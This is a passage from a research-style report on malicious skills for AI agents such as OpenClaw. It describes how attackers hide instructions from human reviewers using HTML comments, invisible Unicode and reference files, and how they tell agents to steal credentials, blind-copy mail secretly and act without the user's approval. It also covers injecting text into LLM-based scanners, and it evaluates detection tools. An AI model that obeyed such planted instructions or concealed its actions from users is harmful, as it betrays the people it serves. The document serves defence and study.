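Unit 42 claims that installing a skill "results in complete control over the agent's identity". On OpenClaw's default settings, the claim about identity is close to correct once the agent is using the skill, because the skill acts through the agent's own logged-in accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rates harmful code in skills as a critical threat to OpenClaw because skills can do everything the agent can.

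"Complete control" overstates a skill's power over the agent or the computer. The agent may never open the skill, or the model may refuse to follow it, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Trend Micro's test. The operating system still enforces the limits of the user's account, which is why Atomic Stealer had to prompt its victims for the Mac's password. If the user has blocked commands, a skill's scripts can't run on the host. In the default Docker sandbox, they can run but have no network connection.

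These limits apply only to attacks that go through the agent. Users who manually installed a ClawHavoc skill's fake prerequisite ran the malware on their own computers, outside any sandbox around the agent.

An agent that can run any command may also be able to loosen its own restrictions, because OpenClaw keeps its settings on the same computer and lets users change them from the command line. OpenClaw advises treating anyone who can modify those settings as a trusted operator. That could include anyone who wrote a skill script that the agent runs on an unrestricted installation.

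The controls have had bugs, too. GitLab's security advisory database lists a flaw that let a skill's installer write files outside their intended folder, but only through an installation process reserved for administrators. Another flaw affected the check that decides which commands count as safe. Hardy described a similar risk at Tymshare, where the rule for whether a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors", and each new exception risked creating a hole in a program that had been secure.

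### What a restricted agent can't do

The basic difficulty with restricting agents is that limits that block malicious actions can also block useful ones. The sandbox that would have stopped rankaj from stealing keys would also have stopped it from fetching the weather. OpenClaw's May guidance includes a strict starting configuration that lets the agent exchange messages but not run commands, read or write files, or schedule tasks. This defends well against malicious skills, but an agent set up this way could not run the script in Anthropic's PDF skill or open the form.

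Users may have to loosen the sandbox a lot to run some skills. These skills depend on extra programs that must be inside the container. Installing them in a running container requires network access, a writable file system and root access, and the default settings withhold at least the first two. Users can instead prepare a container with the programs already installed, which is safer but more work than most people will do for a single skill.

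VirusTotal recommends blocking all outgoing connections except to named services. Under this rule, rankaj's script could have reached Open-Meteo but not the attacker's address. The rule works less well when the attacker uses a service that the agent needs. Unit 42 describes a group of Polymarket skills that stole cryptocurrency keys and sent them out through Telegram. Many people talk to OpenClaw through Telegram, so a rule that allowed the agent to use it might also have let the stolen keys through. A network rule would have done even less to prevent money-radar's biased financial advice if the user had allowed the skill to fetch its product list.

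VirusTotal also suggests giving the agent short-lived keys that work for only one task. A thief would then get much less from the .env file, though a malicious skill could still misuse a key while it was valid.

The closest an OpenClaw user can come to restricting a single skill is to give it its own agent. Each agent can have its own list of skills, tools and sandbox, so a user could put a weather skill in an agent with no access to email or personal files. Agents can message each other by default, so the separation is incomplete unless the user also changes those settings. For stronger isolation, OpenClaw advises running agents under separate operating system accounts or on separate machines.

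This arrangement suits a weather skill because the skill needs few permissions. A skill that answers email has to read the inbox and send messages, and both permissions are useful to an attacker. The user can approve each message by hand, but then the agent can only draft replies, not send them on its own.

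## How do skills hide instructions from the people who read them?

Someone deciding whether to install a skill often sees different text from what the model sees. The person usually looks at a formatted web page or skims the top of SKILL.md. The model receives the whole file as plain text, including anything the page leaves out, and may also open other files in the folder. Some attackers use this difference to give the model instructions that the person never sees. Others leave the instructions visible but make them look too ordinary to question.

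VirusTotal published *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) after analyzing 35,878 skills. Not all malicious skills hide their instructions; many of the first ClawHavoc skills had the harmful command in their opening paragraph. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé confirmed 131 malicious skills across three repositories and judged that 82 of them posed as harmless.

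### Text that a formatted page leaves out

SKILL.md files use Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and links. Sites such as ClawHub and GitHub display these files as formatted pages. A Markdown file can also contain HTML comments, which are notes that web browsers do not display. People reading the formatted page will not see these comments, but the agent may pass them to the model with the rest of the file.

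Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, added a malicious comment to the end of an otherwise legitimate skill and gave it to DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air. A reviewer reading the formatted page could not see the comment, but it influenced both models. Their answers included plans to use sensitive tools, which falls short of actual theft. Corbridge, in *Update #40*, describes a demonstration of the same technique on ClawHub's own pages.

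An attacker can also write instructions in characters that most programs do not display, such as the "tag" characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every letter and symbol. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrates how someone could add such instructions to a real skill from OpenAI. Certain models, including some versions of Gemini, Claude and Grok, can read them. A person who opened the file in an ordinary text editor would probably see only OpenAI's text.

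Invisible text seems to be uncommon in real attacks. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 157 malicious skills from two repositories, SkillsMP and skills.rest, and labelled 632 harmful or unsafe features in them. Only 16 of these were instructions hidden in comments, invisible characters or similar places.

### Instructions in another file

An attacker can keep malicious instructions out of SKILL.md by putting them in another file that SKILL.md refers the agent to. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security tester who inflated the download count of his own demonstration skill, put its real instructions in rules/logic.md, according to Corbridge. When people ran the skill, it contacted a remote server and displayed a picture made of text characters, with a message that they had been hacked.

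The reference to the other file can be very short. Liu and colleagues found a near-exact copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill, with 487 lines instead of 484. The three extra lines were an instruction to run a "backup script", which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. Those lines look harmless because an author might reasonably want a backup before the agent edits a presentation. The copy was named Full Upload Injected PPTX, so it may have been a researcher's test rather than an attempt to fool the public, but an attacker could use the same method under a less revealing name.

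Scripts offer even more room to hide instructions. better-polymarket, the betting skill with a hidden reverse shell, contained over 460 lines of well-structured Python. VirusTotal says it passes the "squint test", meaning a developer who scrolled through it quickly would think it safe. The attacker started the attack from a function named "warmup", which sounds like a routine check, and suppressed any errors it caused.

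Etteib and colleagues point out that an attacker can also write instructions to the model inside a script's comments. The computer ignores comments when it runs the script, so a programmer looking for harmful code may skip them, but a model that reads the script might not ignore them.

### Setup steps, backups and company policy

Many attackers label their instructions as something ordinary instead of hiding them. The best-known example is the false prerequisites on ClawHub, which were presented as routine setup.

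Other labels make theft sound routine. Flow Nexus, a workflow skill in the study by Liu and colleagues, collected credentials and sent them to a service labeled "analytics". The skill that Bitdefender caught stealing private keys labeled the theft "sync", and the PowerPoint skill labeled its uploads a backup. These labels are good cover because legitimate analytics, sync and backup features can also copy the user's data to another computer.

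Some skill authors added text that would reassure a reader skimming for privacy problems. One publisher imitated 85 brands and put the same 26 lines in every skill, including the slogan "Your credentials, your choice" and a promise never to transmit credentials. The installation step fetched and ran a program from the attacker's server.

An attacker can also write instructions in the style of a policy. AI Truthfulness Enforcer, another skill in the same study, posed as a safety tool. It had a "mandatory activation protocol" and five passages meant to override the agent's existing instructions. Language this forceful would be a warning sign in most skills, but a user who wanted stricter rules for their agent could easily have taken it for thoroughness.

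*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a similar disguise in a file that is not a skill. The security company Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, on a customer's computer. The file looked like 13 kilobytes of engineering guidelines, and it led the agent to install a harmful package. The company's researchers say the length and mundane tone helped, because the agent refuses a short request to install the same kind of package. If they are right, padding both bores human readers and gives the model a plausible reason to comply. An attacker could pad a SKILL.md in the same way.

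### Orders not to tell the user

A skill's author can also try to hide what it does from the user after installation. Liu and colleagues describe an email skill that told the agent to blind-copy a particular address on any message with several recipients. The instructions also told the agent not to ask for permission and included the words "do NOT mention in conversation".

The researchers treat the address as an attacker's. It could instead have belonged to a skill author who wanted copies of their own mail. SkillsMP collects skills from public GitHub projects, and some people presumably wrote theirs for personal use. Either way, anyone else who installed the skill would be sending private mail to a stranger.

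Another skill, Slack Bridge, banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. Across the dataset, the researchers counted 20 instructions to keep something secret, 12 to act without the user's approval and 4 to work silently. A single skill can account for several of these instructions.

Anyone who reads the file can see such instructions, and an innocent reason for them is hard to find. They work on users who never open the file and rely on the agent to report what it has done.

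### evilweather and the working forecast

evilweather, whose one-line command showed the London weather and then tried to add an attacker's login key, had its whole attack in plain view. Its author, an account named fobonacci404, offered the command in SKILL.md as a "Quick one-liner" for installing or testing the skill. According to VirusTotal's analysis, the forecast came from wttr.in, a real weather service. Adding the key displayed nothing, and the command discarded any error message, so the user saw a normal forecast whether the attack succeeded or failed. An agent that checked the output would have reached the same wrong conclusion. If the attack did succeed, deleting the skill afterwards would not remove the key.

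A working result helps hide malicious instructions because most people test a tool by trying it, and if it works they have no reason to open its files. A failure would lead them to read the error message and perhaps open the files to find the cause, where they might notice something strange. But a weather skill's forecast, for example, shows only that the first part of the command worked. It would look the same if the author had added ten more steps after that part.

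VirusTotal based this explanation on the command, not on a study of users. But other attackers seem to have made the same calculation. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports on TrojanPony, a campaign that the company AIR Security dates back to July 2026. The attackers copied well-known skills and plug-ins for coding agents, added words such as "improved", and made sure the copies mostly did what users expected. On Windows, the copies also installed malware. On 26 November, AIR Security counted 487 public code projects containing the malware, including hundreds of copied skills.

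### How often malicious skills concealed their actions

Liu and colleagues ran suspicious skills in an isolated environment containing fake keys and recorded which files they opened and which addresses they contacted. For each skill they confirmed as malicious, two of the researchers separately compared its behaviour with its documentation. They labelled a behaviour a "shadow feature" only if both judged that nobody could have inferred it from the documentation. They found shadow features in 115 of the 157 malicious skills (73%).

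The two researchers agreed on about 91% of the labels. Their kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83 out of a possible 1. This is high, but they had already judged the skills malicious, so both began the comparison with an opinion.

| Kind of shadow feature | Share of all shadow features |
|---|---|
| Connections to undocumented addresses | 47.2% |
| Actions that occur only under certain conditions | 18.4% |
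| Code disguised by encoding or similar means | 11.0% |
| Instructions in comments or other markup | 6.7% |
| Others, such as silent changes to files | 16.7% |

Stealth Ops, an example of the second kind, downloaded further code only under conditions such as having root access, running on a company's live system or running outside working hours. Someone who tested it on a laptop during working hours might have seen nothing unusual.

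The breakdown suggests that most skill authors concealed things by leaving them out of the description rather than by making text invisible. Of the harmful or unsafe features that the researchers labelled, 84% were in SKILL.md. Users could not have learned about many of these from the description, but they might have by reading the whole file.

The 73% figure warrants some caution because more than half of the sample came from the publisher that imitated 85 brands. Among the other 72 skills, the share with shadow features could be anywhere from 42% to 100%, depending on how many of that publisher's 85 skills had them.

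The study's claim that concealment increases with sophistication is weaker. None of the "basic" skills had shadow features and all of the "advanced" ones did, but only because the researchers' definitions of the two levels required it.

The researchers also recommend comparing a skill's documentation with its behaviour as the most productive way to find malicious skills. They argue that honest developers have no reason to hide functions, but honest developers sometimes forget to document them. The researchers labelled shadow features only in malicious skills, so we can't tell from their study how many harmless skills would fail the same comparison.

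### What would a careful reader catch?

The raw SKILL.md shows a reader more than the repository's page does, but not everything that the model or the computer may read.

| Concealment | On the formatted page | In the raw SKILL.md | What the reader needs to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Not visible | Visible | Read the raw file |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Not visible | Usually not visible | Use a tool that reveals them |
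| Instructions in a reference file or script | At most a mention of the file | At most a mention of the file | Open every file, including comments in code |
| False setup step, backup or policy | Visible | Visible | Question whether the task requires it |
| Order not to tell the user | Visible | Visible | Read to the end |
| Encoded command | Visible but unreadable | Visible but unreadable | Decode it without running it, or refuse the skill |
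| Harm inside a compiled program | Not visible | Not visible | Have the program analysed |

Reading the raw file is most useful for catching HTML comments and instructions to keep something secret, because a harmless skill rarely needs either. It would also have exposed evilweather to someone who knew what the login file was for, but a beginner might have seen only a weather command ending in a long string of random characters.

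False backups are harder to spot because the reader has to judge the purpose of an instruction that looks reasonable. Comparing the copied PowerPoint skill with the original would have been more effective than reading it closely, because the comparison would have shown the three added lines at once. This works only if the reader knows that an original exists and where to find it.

A user cannot tell from a skill's name or length whether it needs close inspection. Liu and colleagues found a reverse shell in a skill called math-calculator. They also found no relationship between the size of SKILL.md and the number of harmful features in the skill.

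Reading a skill's instructions is least useful when the malware is in compiled code. The TrojanPony skills started a genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. Windows also loaded an altered library file from the same folder, which then installed the malware. A careful reader might wonder why a skill for a coding agent needed a text editor's updater, but could not have found the malware by reading the instructions.

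## Why is a skill file hard to check before it runs?

A scanner is a program that judges a skill from its files. It can open every file in the folder, decode text and reveal invisible characters within seconds, so many of the tricks that fool a hurried reader should fail against it. But it still has to determine whether what it finds is harmful, usually by static inspection, which means examining the files without running the skill.

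### Ordinary sentences have no signature

Antivirus programs traditionally look for signatures, patterns of code or fingerprints of whole files that researchers have already linked to malware. This works well when attackers reuse code. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the reverse shell in the math-calculator skill with one in a malicious Python package. The two were nearly identical apart from the attacker's address, so a pattern written for the package would also match the skill.

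A malicious skill may contain no fixed pattern for a scanner to match. One fake Google Workspace skill listed a program as a prerequisite, much as a phishing email tells an employee to install an urgent update. The attacker could have called the program a driver or a plug-in and written the request in any language, so a rule that matches one wording would miss the others. A rule broad enough to match them all would also flag the installation steps in legitimate skills.

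### The same instruction can be honest or harmful

"Read the configuration file and send a report" is a reasonable instruction in a skill that helps a company's support staff diagnose a fault, but it would look like theft in a recipe skill. Even in the support skill, whether the instruction is legitimate depends on what the file contains and who receives the report, which it doesn't specify.

The details that show a skill is malicious are often in files other than SKILL.md. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a troubleshooting skill. Its SKILL.md contains an instruction to prepare a bundle of diagnostic information. A settings file adds the user's Amazon cloud credentials to the bundle and specifies an upload address, and a script sends the bundle there. A scanner that checked each file separately might find only a request for diagnostics, a copied file and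 an upload. It has to trace the credentials from the settings file to the script to detect the theft.

This ambiguity also causes false alarms. Etteib and colleagues reviewed the skills their scans had wrongly flagged and found that some warned users about malware and others contained fake passwords for testing.

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it helps to consider a skill's purpose. The paper's detector uses a small language model to work out what a skill is for and what access it should need. The detector found 96% of the malicious skills in one test set with this step, but 29% without it, because the model tended to clear a skill when it had no stated purpose to compare the behaviour with. But the detector takes the purpose from SKILL.md, which the attacker writes, so a false label such as "backup" could mislead it.

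### The result depends on the model and the task

A harmful instruction does nothing unless a model follows it. Trend Micro found that two models reacted differently to the same malicious skill, so nobody could have predicted the outcome from the skill's files alone.

Guo and colleagues tried to build working attacks for a single coding agent. They could confirm an effect for about 95% of their candidate skills with harmful code, compared with 76% of those that relied on instructions alone. For instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters, the figure was 63%.

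Whether a skill does harm can also depend on the task. The email skill's instruction to blind-copy a stranger applied only to messages with several recipients. A user who tested the skill by writing to one friend would have seen nothing wrong. A scanner could have found the instruction in the text, but could not have determined how often the user's work would trigger it.

### Two harmless skills can combine into an attack

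Most scanners check one skill at a time, but an agent may have many installed. Suppose one skill collects customer reviews from the web and another runs commands that it receives as text. Both may be useful and contain nothing malicious. But if the agent passes a review to the second skill, whoever wrote the review may be able to run commands on the user's computer without having published either skill.

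*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists nine kinds of dangerous skill combination. Its tool labels each skill by what it produces, such as unchecked text from the internet or private data, and by what it does with the material it receives, such as running it or sending it elsewhere. A skill that produces private data and a skill that sends data out could together leak that data. The 2,500 skills in the study form more than three million pairs, and the labels make checking them manageable.

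The researchers' evidence that such attacks are a widespread danger is weak. They drew a network of 499 risky skills connected by 75,373 links and concluded that a "risk highway" had already formed. But the network links any two skills with the same type of risk, so two skills that could each leak data are linked even if neither could pass anything to the other. The researchers did not test the links as attacks or measure how often the tool was right.

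The known campaigns on ClawHub did not depend on combinations of skills, but such combinations could be harmful in principle. They are hard for a repository to check because its operators can't know which skills a user will install together, so the check would probably have to run on the user's own computer.

### How scanners reach a verdict

A rule-based scanner compares a skill's files with a fixed list of suspicious features, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. It typically takes less than a second, gives the same answer every time and can show which line triggered it. But it has little to match when the harmful instructions are in ordinary language. On MalSkillBench, a collection of skills for testing scanners, the rules in a scanner from the software company Sentry found only 5% of the generated skills that had one to three harmful sentences among harmless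 instructions. SkillScan-Security, a rule-based tool with broader rules, found 84% of all the malicious skills in the collection, but it also flagged 64% of the harmless ones.

A language-model scanner asks a model whether a skill's files are malicious. The model can recognise malicious instructions even when the wording is new, and can compare a request with the skill's purpose. But the verdict depends on which model is used. SkillProbe ran its tool with eight models on the 20 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The share marked as needing review ranged from 5% to 45% across the models, and nobody established which model was right.

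A scanner that uses a language model is also vulnerable to prompt injection. The model receives the skill in the same input as its own instructions, so an attacker can include text meant to influence the scanner, such as a claim that a security team has already approved the skill. The scanner usually has no access to the user's accounts, but the attacker only needs it to judge a malicious skill safe. A plausible but false explanation of what the skill does can have the same effect, even if it contains no instructions to the model.

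Mixed systems, such as Wang and colleagues' MalSkills, use rules to find suspicious passages and a language model to interpret them. In MalSkills, the model lists specific operations with their line numbers, and the final judgement then uses a summary of those operations instead of the raw files. This should give an attacker's prose less influence, though the researchers accept that the prose could still mislead the system.

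Without the language model's final judgement, MalSkills wrongly flagged 49% of harmless skills, up from 5%. Without the rules that find suspicious operations, it detected 27% of malicious skills, down from 92%. Removing the model from the first stage or the rules from the last made almost no difference, so a simpler system might have done as well on these particular attacks.

### What MalSkillBench tested

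Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench because the known malicious skills were too similar to test scanners properly. The team recovered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and its mirrors, including deleted skills that survived in the history of public code projects, and two researchers checked every one. A fake prerequisite appeared in 607 of them (86%), and two accounts had published 569 (81%). Only 12 tried to change the agent's own goals, identity or instructions. A scanner that recognised only fake prerequisites would score well on this sample.

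To cover other attacks, the researchers generated 3,214 more skills. They sorted attacks into 108 combinations, based on whether the harm was in code, in instructions or split between the two, what it did, and how an attacker would insert it. A language model without the usual safety refusals wrote skills for each combination, drawing on known malware and prompt injections. The researchers ran each skill in an isolated environment with a real coding agent, recorded what happened, and kept only those with a confirmed effect. Another 27 came from the test files of existing scanners, which brought the total to 3,944. For comparison, they used 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills.

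"Confirmed" means less for attacks made only of instructions, because a second language model judged most of them from the agent's reply, and a skill also counted as confirmed if the agent noticed the attack and refused. However, two reviewers agreed with the labels on all 300 generated skills they sampled.

The table gives results for five of the scanners. Sentry's range on real skills is calculated from its separate scores for different kinds of attack.

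| Scanner | Malicious skills found, all 3,944 | Malicious skills found, 703 real ones | False alarms on 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and language model | 98.4% | 92–96% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, rules and language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, language model | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan, rules | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal, many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

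VirusTotal's detection rate depends heavily on the choice of samples. It found 99% of the real skills that delivered malware but only 9% of those that stole credentials directly, and most of the real skills delivered malware. No antivirus engine had flagged the "Yahoo Finance" skill in February. The most likely explanation for the later 99% rate is that the companies behind the engines had added the ClawHavoc files to their lists by the time of the test. Signatures work well against known attacks and their copies, but they do little to protect the first victims of a new attack.

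In Guo and colleagues' tests, Sentry's full scanner found 97.6% of the attacks made only of instructions, which contradicts their abstract's statement that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection. The other language-model scanners did do worse on instructions than on code; AI-Infra-Guard's detection rate fell from 99% to 75%. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner did worst on skills that inserted biased or false content into the agent's answers, finding only about a third of them.

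The false-alarm figures may be slightly too high. The researchers assumed that the 4,000 popular skills were harmless because ClawHub had screened them, so a few of the alarms could be correct. The detection rates may not hold for real attacks, because one system generated four-fifths of the malicious skills, and those skills may share patterns that real attackers' skills lack.

The researchers also tried detectors designed for ordinary prompt injection. One of them, Attention Tracker, flagged all 7,944 skills, including the harmless ones. It looks for instructions in places where there should be none, and a skill consists largely of instructions. Pairing such detectors with scanners for ordinary software packages didn't help. When a flag from either tool was enough, the pairs that found nearly all the malicious skills usually flagged most of the harmless ones too. When both tools had to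 agree, the pairs that avoided false alarms found 5% of malicious skills or fewer.

### MalSkills, the attention-based detector and SkillLite

Three newer detectors are designed to keep the high detection rates of language-model scanners while raising fewer false alarms. Their developers tested them on different skills, so the results can't be used to rank them.

| Detector | Malicious skills in the test | Malicious skills found | False alarms on harmless skills |
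|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 100 real ones from ClawHub | 92% | 5% of 100 |
| Attention-based detector | 21 with planted instructions | 52% | 0% of 120 |
| SkillLite | 3,944 in MalSkillBench | 87% | 5% of 4,000 |
| SkillLite | 2,863 in SkillTrustBench | 96% | 5% of 1,643 |
| SkillLite | 157 real ones | 74% | 5% of 299 |

MalSkills traces how data moves between a skill's files, so it can connect the three parts of the troubleshooting example. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed duplicates. These came from publicly reported attacks, many of them easy to recognise. On the same test, Cisco's scanner found slightly more malicious skills than MalSkills but raised more than four times as many false alarms. MalSkills' results also depend on which language model it uses. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of GPT-5.3-Codex,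 it found 70% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones.

Its results on public repositories are more useful for judging false alarms. It flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and the researchers confirmed 400 of those as malicious. The other 220 are about 0.15% of the skills it scanned, far below the 5% in the laboratory. The rates may differ because the popular ClawHub skills used as the harmless group in the laboratory test run more commands and install more programs than the average public skill. Nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed.

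Etteib and colleagues designed their attention-based detector to use little compute. Attention is the part of a language model's calculation that determines how strongly each piece of text affects the rest. The detector feeds a skill to a very small model, ranks its passages by the attention they attract and sends the top five to a larger model for judgement. The researchers reason that an agent won't follow a planted instruction unless the instruction attracts attention. This is plausible, but the small model's attention may differ from that of the user's agent.

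In the laboratory, the detector found 11 of the 21 malicious skills. The larger model found only 10 when it judged every passage, so the ranking reduced the larger model's work without reducing the number of malicious skills found. In most of the missed cases, the ranking had picked out the planted instruction, but the larger model then classified it as safe. Scanning about 135,000 public skills cost an estimated $34.

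The researchers report better results on public skills, but both of their main figures need qualification. They report a precision of 83%, the share of flagged skills that were malicious, but this excludes 80 security tools and 121 skills on which the two reviewers disagreed. If all the disputed skills were harmless, precision would be 47%. They also report that the detector found 83% of the confirmed malicious skills, but that total includes only skills flagged by the detector or their comparison scan, so it omits any that both missed.

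SkillLite uses a small model that a company can run on its own computers, so the company doesn't have to send private skills to an outside service. Rules collect evidence from all of a skill's files, and the model decides whether the skill's purpose justifies what they found. Each skill takes about 20 to 30 seconds to check.

Ou and colleagues tested SkillLite more broadly than the other two teams tested theirs. Their most informative result is the 74% on real skills, because Liu and colleagues had run those 157 skills and confirmed that they were malicious. The 96% on SkillTrustBench probably overstates how well SkillLite performs, since the researchers excluded 1,014 skills labelled "suspicious", which are likely to include the hardest cases. SkillLite also shares authors with MalSkillBench and with the study behind the 157 skills, so these tests were not fully independent.

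### Can static inspection work at all?

Despite these difficulties, static inspection can catch most of the malicious skills people have found so far. MalSkills found 92 of 100 distinct malicious skills from ClawHub, and Cisco's scanner found 98% of the 703 in MalSkillBench. SkillLite did less well on a harder set of real skills but still caught almost three-quarters of them. A repository that ran none of these tools would let through a lot of malware it could have stopped.

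Running every skill in an isolated environment is not an easy replacement either. Wang and colleagues also tested the pipeline that Liu and colleagues had used, which combines rules, a language model and test runs. It found 9 of the 100 malicious skills. This is weak evidence about test runs in general, because the pipeline was designed for research rather than for screening a repository, and its rules filter skills before the later stages examine them. But the result does suggest that adding test runs to a weak scanner won't make it effective.

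The claim that skill files are hard to check is much better supported if it means that static inspection can't guarantee a skill is safe. Several of these scanners are free to download, so an attacker can try a skill against them before publishing it. But none of the main tests of the three newer detectors let an attacker revise a skill after seeing the verdict. The security company Trail of Bits reported in June 2026 that malicious skills could get past existing scanners. Checking a skill's files also can't cover later changes to the pages it links to.

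A scanner's high score on one test also doesn't reliably predict its score on another. Ou and colleagues found that a scanner called SkillWard caught 82% of the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench but 7% of the 157 real malicious skills.

False alarms limit how strict a repository can be. ClawHub listed more than 64,000 skills when Guo and colleagues wrote their paper. If nearly all of those were harmless and the scanners' false-alarm rates applied to them, Sentry would wrongly flag about 15,000 skills and SkillLite about 3,200. A repository could, with some effort, have people review 3,200 skills, but automatically blocking that many honest publishers would cause an outcry.

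Some skills would remain doubtful even after a careful review of every file. When SkillLite was tested on the 157 real skills and their harmless counterparts, most of its errors were malicious skills that it missed, whose suspicious behaviour could seem to fit their stated purpose. To judge the email skill, a reviewer would have to find out who owns the blind-copied address and whether the user agreed to send mail there.

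## Can a skill turn harmful after it has been checked?

A skill can turn harmful after it has been checked. A scanner's verdict covers only the files as they were at the time, but an agent may use the skill weeks later. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. If someone uses that gap to change what the agent will read or run, the verdict may no longer apply.

A checked skill can turn harmful in three ways. Its owner can update its files. The owner of a web page that the skill refers to can rewrite the page while the skill's files stay the same. The GitHub project that holds the skill can also pass to a new owner, who can replace everything in it. So far, researchers have documented a criminal campaign that relied on an update, a security company's test that relied on a web page, and 121 skills that a stranger could have taken over.

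A skill installed on a user's computer normally doesn't change until someone updates it. New users are more exposed because they download the repository's current version, which may be shown with the result of an earlier check.

### Clean copies of Paperclip's skills

In July 2026, an attacker published harmless skills on skills.sh and made them malicious six days after they were listed. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign through GitHub records, archived web pages and test runs. The campaign targeted users of two popular AI tools, Browser Use and Paperclip. The Paperclip skills, which cover jobs such as planning tasks and creating new agents, spread much further than the Browser Use skills.

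The real Paperclip project belongs to a GitHub organisation called paperclipai. On 2 July the attacker created an organisation called getpaperclipai and copied the entire project into it, including the skills. skills.sh first recorded installations of the copies on 5 July.

| Date | What happened | What a scan of the skills' own files could have found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | The copies appeared on skills.sh | Nothing harmful |
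| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code to the copied Paperclip program | Nothing harmful, because the code was outside the skills' folders |
| 11 July | The attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places | An instruction to download and run a program |
| 30 July | The attacker made the copied program start the malware during installation | A revised version of the malicious guide |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and projects | |

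The main skill files still described ordinary tasks after 11 July. The attacker put the harmful instructions in a separate setup guide, which an agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The planning skill directed the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which directed it to the guide. An agent could therefore start with a skill that contained no harmful instructions and still run the malware.

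The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned against the genuine package. It also directed the agent to download a small program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so the campaign relied both on an update and on outside content that could change.

The program was an infostealer aimed at software developers. It searched 127 places on Macs and Linux machines and 108 on Windows. It looked for keys for logging in to other computers, credentials for Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services, GitHub logins, database passwords, .env files and the settings of AI coding tools. It sent what it found to the attacker, along with details of the machine. The Paperclip malware targeted credentials that could give the attacker access to an employer's systems, whereas Atomic Stealer, the malware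 in the ClawHavoc campaign, had mainly targeted browsers and cryptocurrency wallets.

Zenity found the skills late on 1 August while running a large batch of skills in an isolated environment for a conference talk. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. But the malicious instructions had been public for three weeks by then.

Other researchers had caught the same attacker much faster on PyPI, the main public repository for Python code. The attacker published two malicious packages there, on 13 and 20 July, and researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The packages were probably easier to recognise because they contained the infostealer, while the skills only downloaded it. Still, the skills' instruction to download a program and immediately run it is a standard warning sign, so a fresh scan of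 every file on 12 July would have had a good chance of finding it.

These package reports also support Zenity's account, since both packages sent stolen data to the same server as the skills. Zenity sells security for agents, and the history of the skills comes mostly from its investigation. However, Vercel and GitHub found the evidence convincing enough to act on within hours.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* attributes the attack's success to patience, but the skills stayed clean for only six days. The article also reports that Zenity found hundreds of package names that somebody had reserved, apparently for future attacks. The packages are empty, so a scanner can find nothing wrong with them.

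Removing the listings did not remove the skills from users' computers, so users have to delete them by hand. Copies may also survive in other public projects. Zenity advises replacing every credential the agent could reach unless the user can rule out that the malware ran.

### What the 1.7 million installs measure

By the time Zenity found the Paperclip copies, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for them. That figure is the sum of the skills' separate counters, so someone who installed six of the skills on each of two computers added twelve to it.

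Most installations were probably of the whole set. On 11 July, the counters showed 7,800 installs for the leading skill and 46,600 for all six together, so each must have had nearly the same number. Several later reached almost 300,000 each. The number of separate installations may therefore be closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million, and the number of people could be much lower, since one person or automated system can install the set many times.

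An install also doesn't show that anything was stolen, because the agent still had to open and follow the setup guide, or the user had to run the attacker's copy of Paperclip. If the user already had the real Paperclip running, the agent might never have opened the guide.

Anyone who installed the skills before 11 July received clean files. These early installs are probably a small part of the total, because the counters were still low that day. The harmless period helped the skills get listed, but they seem to have gained most of their popularity after they became malicious.

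Nobody has published a victim count. TechRadar's headline is *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, but according to the article, Zenity could not say how many people the attack affected.

### AIR's test with brand-landingpage

In June 2026, the security company AIR showed that a skill can become harmful without any change to its files. AIR built a skill called brand-landingpage for interviewing users about their brand and then designing a web page for them with Stitch, Google's design tool. The Hacker News describes how AIR promoted the skill.

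AIR first submitted the skill to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. It was accepted after a few days, and the skill then appeared alongside the whole collection's star count. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

The skill instructed the agent to look up Stitch's documentation online and install any missing software. The link went to an address AIR controlled. At first, it led to Google's real documentation, so anyone who followed it during a review would have found nothing wrong.

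After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. AIR used these messages to count the agents it had reached and reported about 26,000, some on corporate accounts. A criminal could have used the same method to steal files.

### What others could confirm about AIR's test

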